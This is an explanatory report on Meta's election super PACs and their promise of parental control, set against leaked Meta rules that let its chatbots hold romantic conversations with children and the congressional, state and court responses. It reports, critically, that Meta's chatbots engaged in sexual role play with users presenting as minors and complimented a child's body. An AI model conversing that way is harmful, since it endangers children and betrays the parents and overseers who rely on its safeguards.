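# Meta's super PAC, its "parents in charge" message and the AI chatbot controversy

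## Meta's super PAC and its promise to put parents in charge

The American Technology Excellence Project (ATEP) is a super PAC that Meta Platforms, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, launched on 23 September 2025 to help elect state politicians in the United States who favour the AI industry. One of the three aims Meta gave it is to put parents in charge of how their children use apps and AI. Less than six weeks earlier, on 14 August, the news agency Reuters had reported that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Critics say that Meta's talk of parental control draws attention away from laws that would bind the company.

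ATEP is a super PAC. A PAC, or political action committee, raises money to spend on elections. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited amounts, but it may not give money to candidates or plan its spending with them, so it buys its own advertisements, mail and phone calls. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), a critical study of the industry's political money, dates the growth of corporate election spending from the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United v. FEC*.

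An ordinary PAC works on a much smaller scale because it may give a candidate only $5,000 per election. Meta has had one for federal candidates since 2011. That PAC gave $663,200 to 148 current members of Congress between 2021 and 2026, according to contributions.fyi's *Meta Platforms, Inc*, a profile based on public filings. Meta put about a hundred times as much, $65 million, into its super PACs for a single round of state elections.

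### The launch and the choice of state elections

Meta gave the news of ATEP only to Axios. *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation* reported that Brian Baker, a longtime Republican operative, and Hilltop Public Solutions, a Democratic consulting firm, would run the group. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had hired Baker before the 2024 election to improve relations with Republican officials, according to Quartz (2025), which cited the New York Times. Rachel Holland, a Meta spokesperson, said the company was investing "tens of millions" of dollars but could not yet name the states where the group would start.

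Holland also gave Axios the three pillars. The first is to promote and defend American technology companies and American leadership in technology. The second is to advocate for progress in AI. The third, the one about parents, covers both "online apps and AI technologies".

The super PAC focused on state elections because the laws were coming from the states. The federal government had embraced AI and looked unlikely to pass significant rules for it, while state legislatures were actively working on them and, as Axios pointed out, pass bills far more easily than Congress. Engadget's *Meta to launch national super PAC against AI regulation* noted that a federal attempt to ban state AI rules had failed. Holland complained of poorly crafted state proposals on technology, 1,100 of them that year alone, and said they could hurt the United States in its AI race with China. Her figure counts bills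 introduced, not laws passed, and Axios did not report how many dealt with AI or children.

Brian Rice, Meta's vice president of public policy, made the same case in a written statement about a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations". He said Meta wanted to support candidates who embrace AI development, champion the American technology industry and defend the country's lead. In describing them, he did not mention parents, although parental control had been on Meta's list of aims from the first day. Baker did not mention parents either in the statement Quartz quoted, in which he wanted legislators to "champion our tech future, not cede it to global adversaries".

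### Which came first

Before ATEP, Meta had announced a super PAC for California, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California (META California), on 26 August 2025, twelve days after the Reuters report. Fox Business' *Meta launches California Super PAC to support pro-AI policy candidates* described a platform that closely resembled ATEP's: progress in AI, American leadership in technology, and letting parents decide on their children's safety with technology. More than 50 AI bills had come before California's legislature that year, and a Meta spokesperson warned that the state's "regulatory environment could stifle innovation".

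Both promises about parents followed the leak, the first within two weeks and the second within six. On the day ATEP launched, TechCrunch's *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation as state policies mount* connected the group's third pillar to the leaked chatbot rules. The dates alone don't prove that Meta wrote the promise in response. Meta had probably settled on the California group before Reuters published, since twelve days is a short time to plan a political committee and commit tens of millions of dollars to it, but it could have quickly added a line about parents to a finished plan.

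Meta's main request to lawmakers on parental control is app-store parental approval, which would legally require app stores to check a user's age and get a parent's consent before a child downloads an app. Meta makes this request in an undated statement of its policy priorities, where it argues that a patchwork of different laws is cumbersome for parents and protects teenagers unevenly. Meta also describes ATEP there as newly formed, so this version of the statement is later than the leak and can't show whether Meta was already asking for parental control before August 2025.

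Meta's interest in app-store approval is probably older than the scandal, though lobbying records don't prove it. According to contributions.fyi, six quarterly lobbying reports for Meta between January 2025 and September 2026 named the App Store Accountability Act, a bill in Congress on this subject. That period contains seven quarters, so if the six reports cover six different quarters, at least one covers a quarter that ended before July 2025, and Meta was lobbying on the bill before Reuters published anything. But outside firms also lobby for Meta, so several of the reports may cover the same quarter. And lobbyists have to disclose which bills they worked on, but not which side they took.

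Even a long-held position on app stores would explain only part of the third pillar, because app-store approval concerns downloads. Meta's statement of priorities discusses such approval under "Youth", next to the safety settings of its accounts for teenagers, and doesn't mention chatbots there. Its separate entry on AI doesn't mention children. Holland's version of the pillar combined the two subjects by promising parents a say over AI as well.

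### Four groups and $65 million

Two more groups followed in early 2026: Forge the Future Project, which backed Republicans in Texas, and Making Our Tomorrow, which backed Democrats in Illinois. Meta now lists them, along with ATEP and the California super PAC, as the organisations through which it supports state candidates. All four fall under Section 527 of the tax code, which covers political groups.

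These two spent their money on state elections in Texas and Illinois. The Texas money went to primaries, including those for comptroller (the state's chief financial officer) and the legislature, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported, and the Illinois money went to candidates for the state House. Some reports named the wrong elections, including one by Common Dreams, which wrote in February 2026 that the two would work on congressional races in those states.

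Most of the money went to the two older groups. ATEP received $45 million and the California super PAC $20 million, and the New York Times called the total Meta's biggest election investment to date. ATEP's share also pays for the work outside California, and the Houston Chronicle described Forge the Future as backed by that $45 million. Meta funded the Illinois committee directly. Follow the Money IL's *Making Our Tomorrow*, a summary of the committee's official record, lists Meta Platforms as the only donor, with one payment of $750,000 on 12 February 2026. The committee's chair is Brian Rice, the Meta vice president who spoke for ATEP at its launch. The usual press description, "Meta-backed", therefore understates the company's role in the Illinois group.

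ATEP returned $22 million to Meta in two refunds, in July and August 2026, and the California group returned $3 million in August. Anastasakos (2026) relayed these figures from a New York Times report of 16 October in *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*. A Meta spokesperson told the Times that the refunds were part of "adjustments" and declined to answer further questions. ATEP, the national group, returned almost half of what it had received from Meta and kept $23 million. The California group kept $17 million.

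Other AI groups were cutting their spending in the same months, which suggests one possible reason. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found from Federal Election Commission records that the industry's federal super PACs spent far less after the primaries. Only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors campaign finance, told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Meta also builds data centres on a large scale, and its groups had been most active in states that were considering AI laws or a halt to new data centres. But Claypool was talking about the federal groups, so it is only a guess that Meta drew the same lesson.

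The total that Meta's groups had spent by election day, 3 November 2026, is hard to establish. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites the best-known count of the cycle, $79 million across 68 US House and Senate seats, from the writer Molly White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch. That count excludes state races, and the news coverage after the vote appears to contain no similar total for Meta's four groups. The sums that reporters traced to particular races are small beside the $40 million that the groups kept. The California group spent about $1.2 million supporting Xavier Becerra, the Democratic nominee for governor. Reporters traced roughly another $1.3 million to Texas and about $750,000 to Illinois. Filings in other states may well show more.

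### What the groups told voters

Forge the Future received $1.365 million from Meta in February 2026 and spent more than $1.2 million of it on digital advertising, mail and phone calls before the Texas primary in March. Waltens, who reviewed the filings for the news site Texas Scorecard, found that about $495,000 supported Kelly Hancock, a candidate for comptroller. Forge the Future spent between $150,000 and $195,000 supporting each of three state Senate candidates, Trent Ashby, David Cook and Brett Ligon. It spent much less on eight Republicans running for the state House, from just under $9,000 to nearly $38,000 each. E&E News' *Tech cash flows to Texas lawmakers debating data centers* later put Meta's spending on the Texas primaries at $1.3 million.

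Texas legislators expected to return to regulating AI and data centres in their next session, and Meta had not published what it wanted from them. The Hancock advertisement praised the candidate's efforts to keep taxes low and improve education without mentioning AI or data centres, according to a Houston Chronicle story reproduced in part in The Weaker Party's blog post *Meta launches Texas campaign to get AI-friendly Republicans elected in March primary* (2026). The newspaper could not immediately obtain the full advertisements for Ashby and Ligon.

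The link with children's safety is closer in Illinois. Making Our Tomorrow supported four Democrats in the state House primary of 17 March 2026: Paul Kendrick, Adam Braun, Aja Kearney and Jaime Andrade, the only incumbent. *Unprecedented independent expenditures in state races* (Miller, 2026) reported that it had spent $561,000 by the Friday before the vote, most of it on Kendrick ($230,000) and Braun ($172,000). Meta had pledged "to stay positive", that is, to praise its own candidates without attacking their opponents. By contrast, Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC, spent nearly $2.5 million that spring against La Shawn Ford, a state legislator running for Congress who had supported regulation of AI and crypto, but Ford still won (Fortune, 2026). Meta's committee also did badly. It spent about $750,000 in total, and only Kendrick won, according to IPM Newsroom's *Super PAC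 scorecard*.

During that campaign, Illinois legislators were preparing to consider a tax on social media platforms, a two-year pause in tax incentives for data centres, and limits on the algorithms that choose what minors see. Rallies' brief summary, *Meta Pours $750K into Illinois Primaries Ahead of Social Media Tax Vote*, lists these measures and also reports that several of the candidates Meta supported had publicly favoured stricter rules for social media and data centres. It does not name the candidates, so the claim is weak evidence on its own. If it is right, Meta either chose candidates on other grounds or hoped for goodwill from people who disagreed with it.

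The House passed Governor JB Pritzker's initiative to limit algorithms and make children's feeds less addictive, as Szalinski reported in *House approves Pritzker initiative to regulate social media algorithms*. The legislature completed passage of the bill on 1 June 2026, according to EPIC's *Illinois passes Children’s Social Media Safety Act* (2026). The act covers addictive feeds and overnight notifications, and requires strong default privacy settings for minors. Meta's election spending had little chance of changing the result, because three of its four candidates had no seat in the legislature that voted and the fourth had just lost his primary. Any return on the money would have had to come in later sessions.

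The coverage of these campaigns describes no advertisement that used the parental-control message. This is weak evidence that the message went unused, because the coverage describes only one advertisement in any detail, and the mail and digital advertising in Illinois could have been different. Leaving out the sponsor's business is also common in this kind of campaign. Fortune reported that advertisements from other AI and crypto groups rarely mentioned their industries. A super PAC that wants friendly legislators first needs its candidates to win, and low taxes may be a better subject in a Texas Republican primary.

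## The leaked chatbot rules and what Meta changed

The leaked chatbot rules were an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Reuters revealed the document in a report that also ran in Canada, on Global News, as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. According to the document, Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules. Staff and contractors used them when building and training chatbots to decide which replies were acceptable. The rules applied to Meta AI, the company's general assistant, and to the other chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Some of these are companion chatbots, which Meta calls "AI characters". They are built to hold personal, continuing conversations, often as an invented character.

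### What the rules allowed with children

Besides "romantic or sensual" conversations, the rules allowed a chatbot to describe a child "in terms that evidence their attractiveness", and one approved sample reply complimented a shirtless eight-year-old on their body. The rules prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. But the minimum age for Facebook and Instagram is 13, according to ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents* (2026), so the prohibition as worded covered only children too young to have an account. Other passages may have protected teenagers, since Reuters quoted only a few lines of a long document.

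Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, so it is good evidence of what the company's written standards allowed. It doesn't show whether chatbots gave children such replies, or how often. The standards did not necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" replies. But contractors used them to train the chatbots, and training was unlikely to remove replies that the contractors had to treat as acceptable. Evelyn Douek, who studies technology companies' regulation of speech at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that the law is unsettled but that producing troubling material is clearly different, morally, from letting users post it.

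In April 2025, the Wall Street Journal had published evidence of what the chatbots actually did. After learning that Meta employees were worried about the companion chatbots, its reporters held hundreds of test conversations over several months, according to the article's text in the AI Incident Database. They found that chatbots engaged in sexual role play with users of any age and that some played sexualised underage characters. One chatbot, using the voice of the wrestler and actor John Cena, engaged in sexual role play with a user who claimed to be a 14-year-old girl, according to 404 Media's *Instagram Is Blocking Minors from Accessing Chatbot Platform AI Studio*. Meta had paid celebrities for the use of their voices and had assured them that it would prevent their use in such conversations.

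A Meta spokesman told the Journal that the reporters' way of using the product was "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". The reporters had set out to provoke sexual conversations, so this is a fair objection to any estimate of how common they were, but it doesn't refute the finding that a user who presented as a child could have one. Four months later, the leaked rules showed that Meta's written standards had allowed romantic conversations with children, though not everything the reporters had encountered.

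### Meta's explanation

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that the examples "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies, and have been removed". He said those policies prohibited both content that sexualises children and sexualised role play between adults and minors. He also said that Meta should never have allowed such conversations and acknowledged that it had enforced its policies inconsistently. The company was revising the document but declined to release the new version.

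This explanation is hard to reconcile with the fact that so many departments approved the document. Meta told the news site Semafor slightly more, in an article that Senator Schatz's office reposted, saying that the "erroneous" notes had been added to the underlying policy document. Someone may therefore have inserted them after the lawyers and the ethicist had approved the rest. But Meta didn't tell Reuters or Semafor who had added the notes, or when.

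The timing also makes a simple oversight less likely. Within three days of the Journal's article in April, accounts registered to minors could no longer open AI Studio, the platform for user-created chatbot characters, according to tests by 404 Media. *Meta's AI chatbots were happy to make things sexual* (Nusca, 2025) reported that Meta also changed how the chatbots behaved. Yet for more than three months after the article, Meta's written standards still permitted romantic conversations with children. Meta removed the passages about children only in August, after Reuters had sent questions about them.

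### New rules, promised controls and a suspension

Meta's first change, announced in August 2025, was to stop its chatbots from talking about sensitive topics with teenagers, according to The Decoder. AP News' *OpenAI and Meta say they're fixing AI chatbots* (2025) reported that by 2 September Meta was also adjusting the chatbots' replies to teenagers who asked about suicide or showed signs of distress.

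New guidelines for the contractors who train the chatbots followed in September. Meta did not publish them, but Business Insider obtained a copy. Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots* linked the guidelines to Meta's August promises. According to a summary by TechBriefly (2025), they prohibited romantic role play with a minor, or with any user who asked the chatbot to play a minor. They also prohibited advice about intimacy to minors, and any content that "enables, encourages, or endorses" child sexual abuse. At least in writing, this reversed the permission in the leaked rules.

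None of these changes gave parents any controls. When Meta launched ATEP on 23 September, promising to put parents in charge, parents could not switch off the companion chatbots. Meta announced that control on 17 October. Mosseri and Wang (2025), the heads of Instagram and of Meta's AI work, set out the plan in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*. Parents would be able to switch off one-on-one chats with AI characters, block particular characters, and see which topics their children discussed with the characters and with Meta AI. Meta AI would remain available whatever a parent chose. Parents could already see whether a teenager was chatting with AI characters, and could limit total time in an app to as little as 15 minutes a day.

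Meta planned to release the new controls early in 2026, first on Instagram. On 23 January it announced that it would instead suspend teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide, starting "in the coming weeks". Meta was building a new version of the characters and wanted to avoid "building the parental controls twice", spokesperson Sophie Vogel told The Verge, according to Ammon News' *Meta is stopping teens from chatting with its AI characters*. The suspension applied to everyone who had given a teenage birthday, and to people who said they were adults but whom Meta's age-prediction software identified as probable teenagers.

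For a parent worried about companion chatbots, the suspension offers more protection than the promised switch would have, because the parent doesn't have to do anything. But parents don't control it. Meta imposed it on every family, including those who might have allowed the characters, and will decide when it ends. It was still in force in mid-2026, when Meta told parents on its help page *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask* that teenagers could chat only with Meta AI. No relaunch appears in the later coverage.

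### What parents could control by late 2026

With AI characters suspended, the controls Meta released in 2026 applied to its assistant. Several work only if a parent has turned on supervision, a set of tools for overseeing a teenager's account. The number of supervised teenagers in the United States had more than doubled in a year, according to Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026). Meta did not say how many there were, so it is unclear how many families the tools reach.

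| Control | What it does | On by default? |
|---|---|---|
| 13+ content setting | Limits Meta AI to replies that Meta considers suitable for teenagers, with no sexual or romantic conversation | Yes, for teenagers' accounts |
| Limited Content setting, extended to AI in July 2026 | Makes Meta AI refuse a wider range of prompts | No, a parent has to choose it |
| Topic insights, from April 2026 | Show a parent up to ten topics from the past seven days, but no messages or replies | No, they require supervision |
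| Suicide and self-harm alerts, from July 2026 | Tell a parent when a chat with Meta AI suggests a risk | Only for parents who use supervision on Instagram |
| Time limits set by a parent | Cap total time in an app, including time spent with AI | No, they require supervision |
| Switching off or blocking AI characters | Promised in October 2025, with no sign of a release | Meta's suspension applies automatically |
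| Switching off Meta AI | Not among the controls Meta has announced | Meta AI stays available |

Parents would learn little from topic insights about the kind of conversation that the leaked rules allowed. In an example on Meta's help page, a teenager asks how to comfort a friend whose siblings ignore him. The parent would see the topic "Relationships", which also covers couples and interactions with AI. Parents can open a topic to see its sub-topics, but Meta displays all of them, whichever one the teenager raised. Parents might therefore see the same thing whether a teenager tried to flirt with Meta AI or asked about a friend's family. Meta describes the topics as a way to start a conversation and suggests questions for parents to ask, such as whether AI has ever made the teenager uncomfortable. Hiding the messages also leaves teenagers some privacy.

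The alerts give parents more specific information. Software looks for signs of suicide or self-harm, and a person reviews each flagged chat before Meta notifies the parent, according to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026). Meta sends the alert even when the teenager's intention is unclear. The alerts began in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, and Meta promised to offer them worldwide by the end of the year. OpenAI had announced distress notifications for parents ten months earlier, in September 2025.

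Coverage also depended on the app. From April, parents could see topics from Instagram, Facebook and Messenger. Hutchinson's *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (2026) reported that the separate Meta AI app was added only on 5 October, when parents could also start choosing the Limited Content setting there. MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026) noted that this release was global. Meta's April list did not include WhatsApp, although the leaked rules had covered chatbots there. The terms in Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) add new default limits on Instagram and Facebook but don't mention chatbots.

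The 13+ setting probably matters most, because it covers teenagers whose parents never open the supervision tools. Meta based it on the film industry's public age-rating guidelines and on feedback from parents, and calls suitable replies its "goal". The evidence that the setting works comes mainly from Meta's descriptions. By Stone's account, the company also had policies against sexualised role play with minors in 2025, but enforced them inconsistently. Independent test conversations like the Journal's, but with the current assistant, would be much better evidence.

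### The messages about Zuckerberg and parental controls

Some Meta employees had wanted parents to be able to turn the chatbots off long before the leak. Their messages were among internal documents that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, obtained from Meta in a lawsuit. They became public on 26 January 2026, three days after Meta announced the suspension. Reuters described them in a report that DZRH News ran in the Philippines as *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026).

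In March 2024 one employee wrote to another that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off". The generative AI group's leaders had "pushed back stating Mark decision", a reference to Mark Zuckerberg. The exchange also mentioned work on "Romance AI chatbots" that would be open to users under 18.

This evidence is second-hand, because the employee was repeating what the group's leaders had said about Zuckerberg's decision. The state chose which documents to cite in its filing, and none of those cited includes anything Zuckerberg wrote. According to other documents in the filing, he wanted some limits. He thought Meta should block sexually explicit conversations with at least younger teenagers and stop adults from using underage characters for romance, according to a message from February 2024.

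But Zuckerberg also wanted fewer restrictions than staff had suggested. According to a summary of a meeting on 20 February 2024, he thought Meta should be "less restrictive than proposed" and should present its approach in terms of "choice and non-censorship". The Journal had also reported in April 2025, citing people familiar with the decision, that Zuckerberg had pushed for looser guardrails to make the chatbots as engaging as possible. That report makes the March message more believable, although the Journal's sources described guardrails in general, not parental controls.

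Senior staff had objected at the time. Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote in January 2024 that offering adults romantic chatbots that played minors was not "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block them. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, feared that sexual interactions might become teenagers' main use of the companion chatbots, and asked whether Meta wanted its products "to be known for" that.

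Stone replied that New Mexico was "cherry-picking documents" and argued that even those documents showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users. The February message supports this, but it concerns explicit content. Reuters quoted no response from Stone on whether Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls.

The March exchange also weakens Meta's explanation of the leaked rules. If employees were developing romantic chatbots for under-18s in early 2024, a rule that allowed romantic conversations with children looks more like a description of the planned product than an isolated error. The exchange isn't conclusive, because it doesn't show what Meta eventually released or who wrote the rule.

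If the employee's account is accurate, Meta refused to give parents a basic control over its chatbots eighteen months before its super PAC promised to put parents in charge. The company may have sincerely changed its mind in between, and the tools it released in 2026 give parents some new oversight. But the switch it promised in October 2025 was only for AI characters. The employees had asked for a way to turn generative AI off altogether, and in late 2026 parents still could not turn off Meta AI.

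## How Congress, state attorneys general and the courts responded

On 15 August 2025, within a day of the Reuters report, Josh Hawley, the Republican chair of the Senate's subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism, opened an investigation into whether Meta's AI products enabled harm to children and whether the company had misled the public or regulators about its safeguards. Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, gave Zuckerberg until 19 September to produce every draft and final version of the leaked chatbot rules. He also asked for Meta's reviews of the risks to minors, any material on those risks that senior leaders had seen, and records of who decided to revise the rules, when and why.

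Complete answers to Hawley's letter would have settled most of what is still unclear about the rules, including whether someone added the "erroneous" notes after the lawyers approved the rest. But the letter was not a subpoena, so Meta had no legal duty to comply. ARY News' *Meta probed over AI chatbot talk with children* reports that the company publicly pointed to the same policies it had cited to Reuters.

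### What the senators asked Meta to do

Ten senators wrote to Zuckerberg on 19 August. Eight were Democrats, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, and two were Republicans, Hawley and Katie Britt of Alabama. Their letter contains eleven questions, which they wanted answered by 1 September (Office of Senator Schatz, 2025). The senators wanted Meta to commit to keeping its chatbots out of romantic relationships with children and to ending targeted advertising to users under 18. They asked who had approved the original policies, what Meta had changed in 2025, and how safety work related to the time it took to release a product. They also asked how long Meta thought a minor should spend with a chatbot, and whether it referred children at risk of self-harm to mental health services.

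Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, went further on 8 September, urging Meta to keep minors away from all its AI chatbots until it could show that they would not endanger children's privacy and safety (Markey, 2025). He had made the same request in September 2023. Meta replied the following month and confirmed that it used teenagers' conversations to train its AI, but by Markey's account it ignored his question about research on the chatbots' emotional effects. In 2025 he asked for that research again, as well as a copy of the leaked rules and an explanation of how staff added and approved the examples in them. He gave Meta until 29 September to respond.

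Markey also wrote that Meta revised the rules only after the Reuters report made them public. Meta had acted slightly earlier, when Reuters sent its questions. This difference hardly affects Markey's argument, because outsiders already had the document by then.

The ten senators and Markey asked what Meta itself would prevent, and Markey wanted minors kept off its chatbots altogether. None of them asked about parental controls. Meta launched ATEP two weeks after Markey's letter and made parental control one of its goals, which was a different remedy from the ones the senators had proposed.

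### The hearing and the GUARD Act

Three parents testified before Hawley's subcommittee on 16 September 2025. Their children had used chatbots from Character.AI and OpenAI, so the testimony was evidence that AI chatbots can harm children, but not that Meta's had. Two days later Hawley widened the investigation. In *Hawley Letter to Meta* (2025), he told Zuckerberg that in many cases parental controls appeared to be "either nonexistent or unworkable". Meta launched its super PAC, ATEP, five days later.

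Hawley attached fourteen new requests. He asked whether Meta had suppressed or delayed research on children, which features it had designed to increase engagement, and how many hours minors spent on its platform by day and by night. He also asked how often users had registered as under 13 and then changed their birth date to an earlier one within an hour. He sent similar demands to other technology companies, according to the title of his office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025). His new deadline was 17 October, the day Meta announced that parents would be able to switch off AI characters, though no public evidence connects the two.

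Meta does not appear to have published a reply to any of these letters. BABL AI's *Senator Hawley Opens Probe Into Meta’s AI Policies Following Child Safety Concerns*, a blog post from an AI auditing company, reports that Zuckerberg declined to testify and that Meta handed over some material, but the post is weak evidence of what Hawley received. Meta's new guidelines for contractors and its later suspension of AI characters for teenagers met some of the senators' demands, but not Markey's demand to keep minors away from every chatbot.

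Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced the GUARD Act on 28 October 2025. The bill would require AI companies to verify users' ages and would ban companion chatbots for minors. It would also require chatbots to disclose regularly that they are not human, and make it a crime to offer minors a chatbot that solicits sexual conduct from them. The ban in the original bill would have applied even if a parent thought a companion chatbot harmless, which contrasts sharply with the parental-control pillar.

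The GUARD Act does not appear to have become law by late August 2026, when Torrez, the New Mexico attorney general, was still asking Congress to legislate. Gioino (2026), in *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*, reported that two other bills on children's safety had left committee in March and gone no further. One, the Kids Online Safety Act, would make platforms responsible for reducing certain harms to minors, which is the kind of law that child-safety groups wanted. The other, the App Store Accountability Act, is the federal bill on app-store parental approval, the kind of law that Meta favours.

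### State attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission

State attorneys general could act without waiting for Congress to pass a law about chatbots because state consumer protection laws already prohibit deceptive business practices, and many also prohibit unfair ones. An attorney general can usually demand documents before suing, and a court can impose a penalty for each violation and order the company to change its conduct. A company may be breaking such a law if it assures parents that its product is safe for children while its own rules allow the product to have romantic conversations with children.

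Ken Paxton, the Republican attorney general of Texas, used these powers on 18 August 2025 to investigate Character.AI and Meta AI Studio, the platform for user-created chatbots. PPC Land reported that he was looking into possible violations of state privacy law and whether the companies had misled children with chatbots presented as mental health services. Romantic conversations with chatbots were not his main concern.

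A week later, on 25 August, 44 attorneys general wrote to thirteen AI companies, including Meta, OpenAI, Google and Character Technologies. They represented 42 states and two territories, according to Quartz. Two Republicans and two Democrats led the group. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of State Attorneys General Issues Letter to AI Industry Leaders* (2025) lists them as Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee, Alan Wilson of South Carolina, Kwame Raoul of Illinois and Jeff Jackson of North Carolina.

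In their letter, the attorneys general demanded that the companies' policies include guardrails against sexualising children. They admitted that governments had been too slow to deal with the harm social media did to children, promised not to repeat the mistake, and warned, "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it." The letter had no legal force, but it showed the companies how the attorneys general might argue a case. Skrmetti said that an algorithm that goes astray can be fixed, whereas Meta's staff had adopted guidelines that "affirmatively authorize grooming". Written guidelines like these are much better evidence of what a company knew than an unexpected reply from a chatbot.

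Skrmetti's office also overstated that evidence. The Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (2025) announced that Meta had approved "sexualized roleplay" with children as young as eight. The passages Reuters published were bad but less extreme than that, and a court would notice the difference.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, followed on 11 September 2025 by ordering seven companies, including Meta and, separately, Instagram, to explain how they tested companion chatbots for harm to minors, made money from users' engagement, enforced age limits, and informed parents of the risks. The FTC issued the orders under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it compel companies to supply information for a study without accusing them of anything. Such a study can lead to a lawsuit, but slowly. The FTC sent similar orders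 to social media and video companies in December 2020 and did not publish its staff's report until September 2024.

### New Mexico wins restrictions on chatbots

New Mexico's case against Meta predated the leak and mainly concerned Facebook and Instagram. Torrez accused Meta of designing them to addict young users and of failing to protect children from sexual exploitation. The state had filed the internal messages about companion chatbots as evidence, but the jury's verdict in March 2026 was about Facebook and Instagram. The jury found that Meta had misrepresented their safety for young users, according to GDN Online. It counted 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and imposed $375 million in penalties, or $5,000 per violation.

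Judge Bryan Biedscheid then ruled in August that Meta had also created a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a whole community. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explained that he compared Meta to one of several polluting factories, meaning the company could be liable for contributing substantially to the harm even if other platforms contributed too. Meta itself had raised the comparison to try to limit the remedies.

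Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay another $567 million. Of this, $420 million will fund treatment for young people, as Ortutay and Yu (2026) reported, and the rest will go towards purposes such as awareness and prevention. He also ordered changes to the platforms under a five-year decree, according to Hay, Knauth and Jones. These include tighter limits on adults' contact with minors and safeguards for AI chatbots. Torrez described the chatbot measure as a direct ban on romantic and sexualised interactions with minors.

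This order is the clearest legal restriction on Meta's chatbots to come out of the cases against the company, but it is narrow. PBS noted that it covers only children in New Mexico, that Meta has no deadline for carrying it out, and that the company has said it will appeal. In April, Meta threatened to withdraw its apps from the state. The ban resembles what Meta's contractor guidelines have required since September 2025, but unlike the guidelines, it can be changed only by a court.

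### The multistate settlement

The largest case, over the design of social media, ended a few weeks later. A coalition of states had sued Meta in 2023, almost two years before the leak. They alleged that Meta had built features that drove compulsive use by children, misled the public about the risks, and collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. The last claim was under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a federal law that state attorneys general can enforce. The Star's *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026) reported that 29 states brought that claim at the trial in Oakland, while California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey brought claims under consumer protection law.

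The trial began on 18 August 2026 and stopped after little more than a week, when the parties announced a settlement. Reports valued it at $17 billion or $18 billion. The multistate settlement is worth up to $17.1 billion, and AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) reached about $18 billion by adding a separate agreement with Texas. Reports also give the number of attorneys general as 51 or 52, probably because some included Texas. Florida and New Mexico do not appear among the participants.

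Both totals are maximums. Meta has to pay $12.19 billion over ten years, and will owe the full $17.1 billion only if other platforms agree to similar safety terms and payments, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026). The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, doubted they would. Even so, Meta (2026) called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures. If they did, Meta would owe almost $5 billion more, but its competitors would be under the same limits.

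| | New Mexico order | Multistate settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | New Mexico | 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories |
| Money | $567 million, in addition to the jury's $375 million | $12.19 billion, rising to $17.1 billion if other platforms join |
| Limit on use by under-18s | 90 hours a month | Two hours a day by default, or about 60 hours a month |
| AI chatbots | Ban on romantic and sexualised interactions with minors | No such ban |
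| Duration | Five years | Ten years for most obligations |

The settlement gives parents a large role. Only a parent can lift the daily limit or the default block on using the apps between midnight and 6 a.m., and Meta must provide better tools for supervising a teenager's account, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Parents cannot waive other terms, which require Meta to hide the number of likes from users under 18 and remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. The settlement also bars Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features, which could limit what it can promise parents.

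The settlement terms that the California attorney general published do not mention chatbots. Torrez confirmed the omission when he told Gioino that he had hoped for a national settlement with "a direct ban on romantic and sexualized AI chatbot interactions with minors". The time limits cover all time on Facebook and Instagram, so they may indirectly reduce teenagers' use of Meta AI, but they do not restrict what the assistant may say. The omission is understandable because the lawsuit predates the leaked rules, but it means that the settlement is not evidence that Meta has resolved the complaints about its chatbots.

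Meta presented the agreement as part of its "longstanding efforts to empower parents". That description fits some of the terms but omits that the states had to take Meta to trial first. Unlike most of Meta's supervision tools, the default limits protect teenagers whose parents do nothing. Fairplay, a child advocacy group, still thought the settlement "too focused on offering parents tools rather than restricting harmful features". The Center for Democracy and Technology, which defends civil liberties online, welcomed the additional choices for families but feared that stronger age checks would invade every user's privacy.

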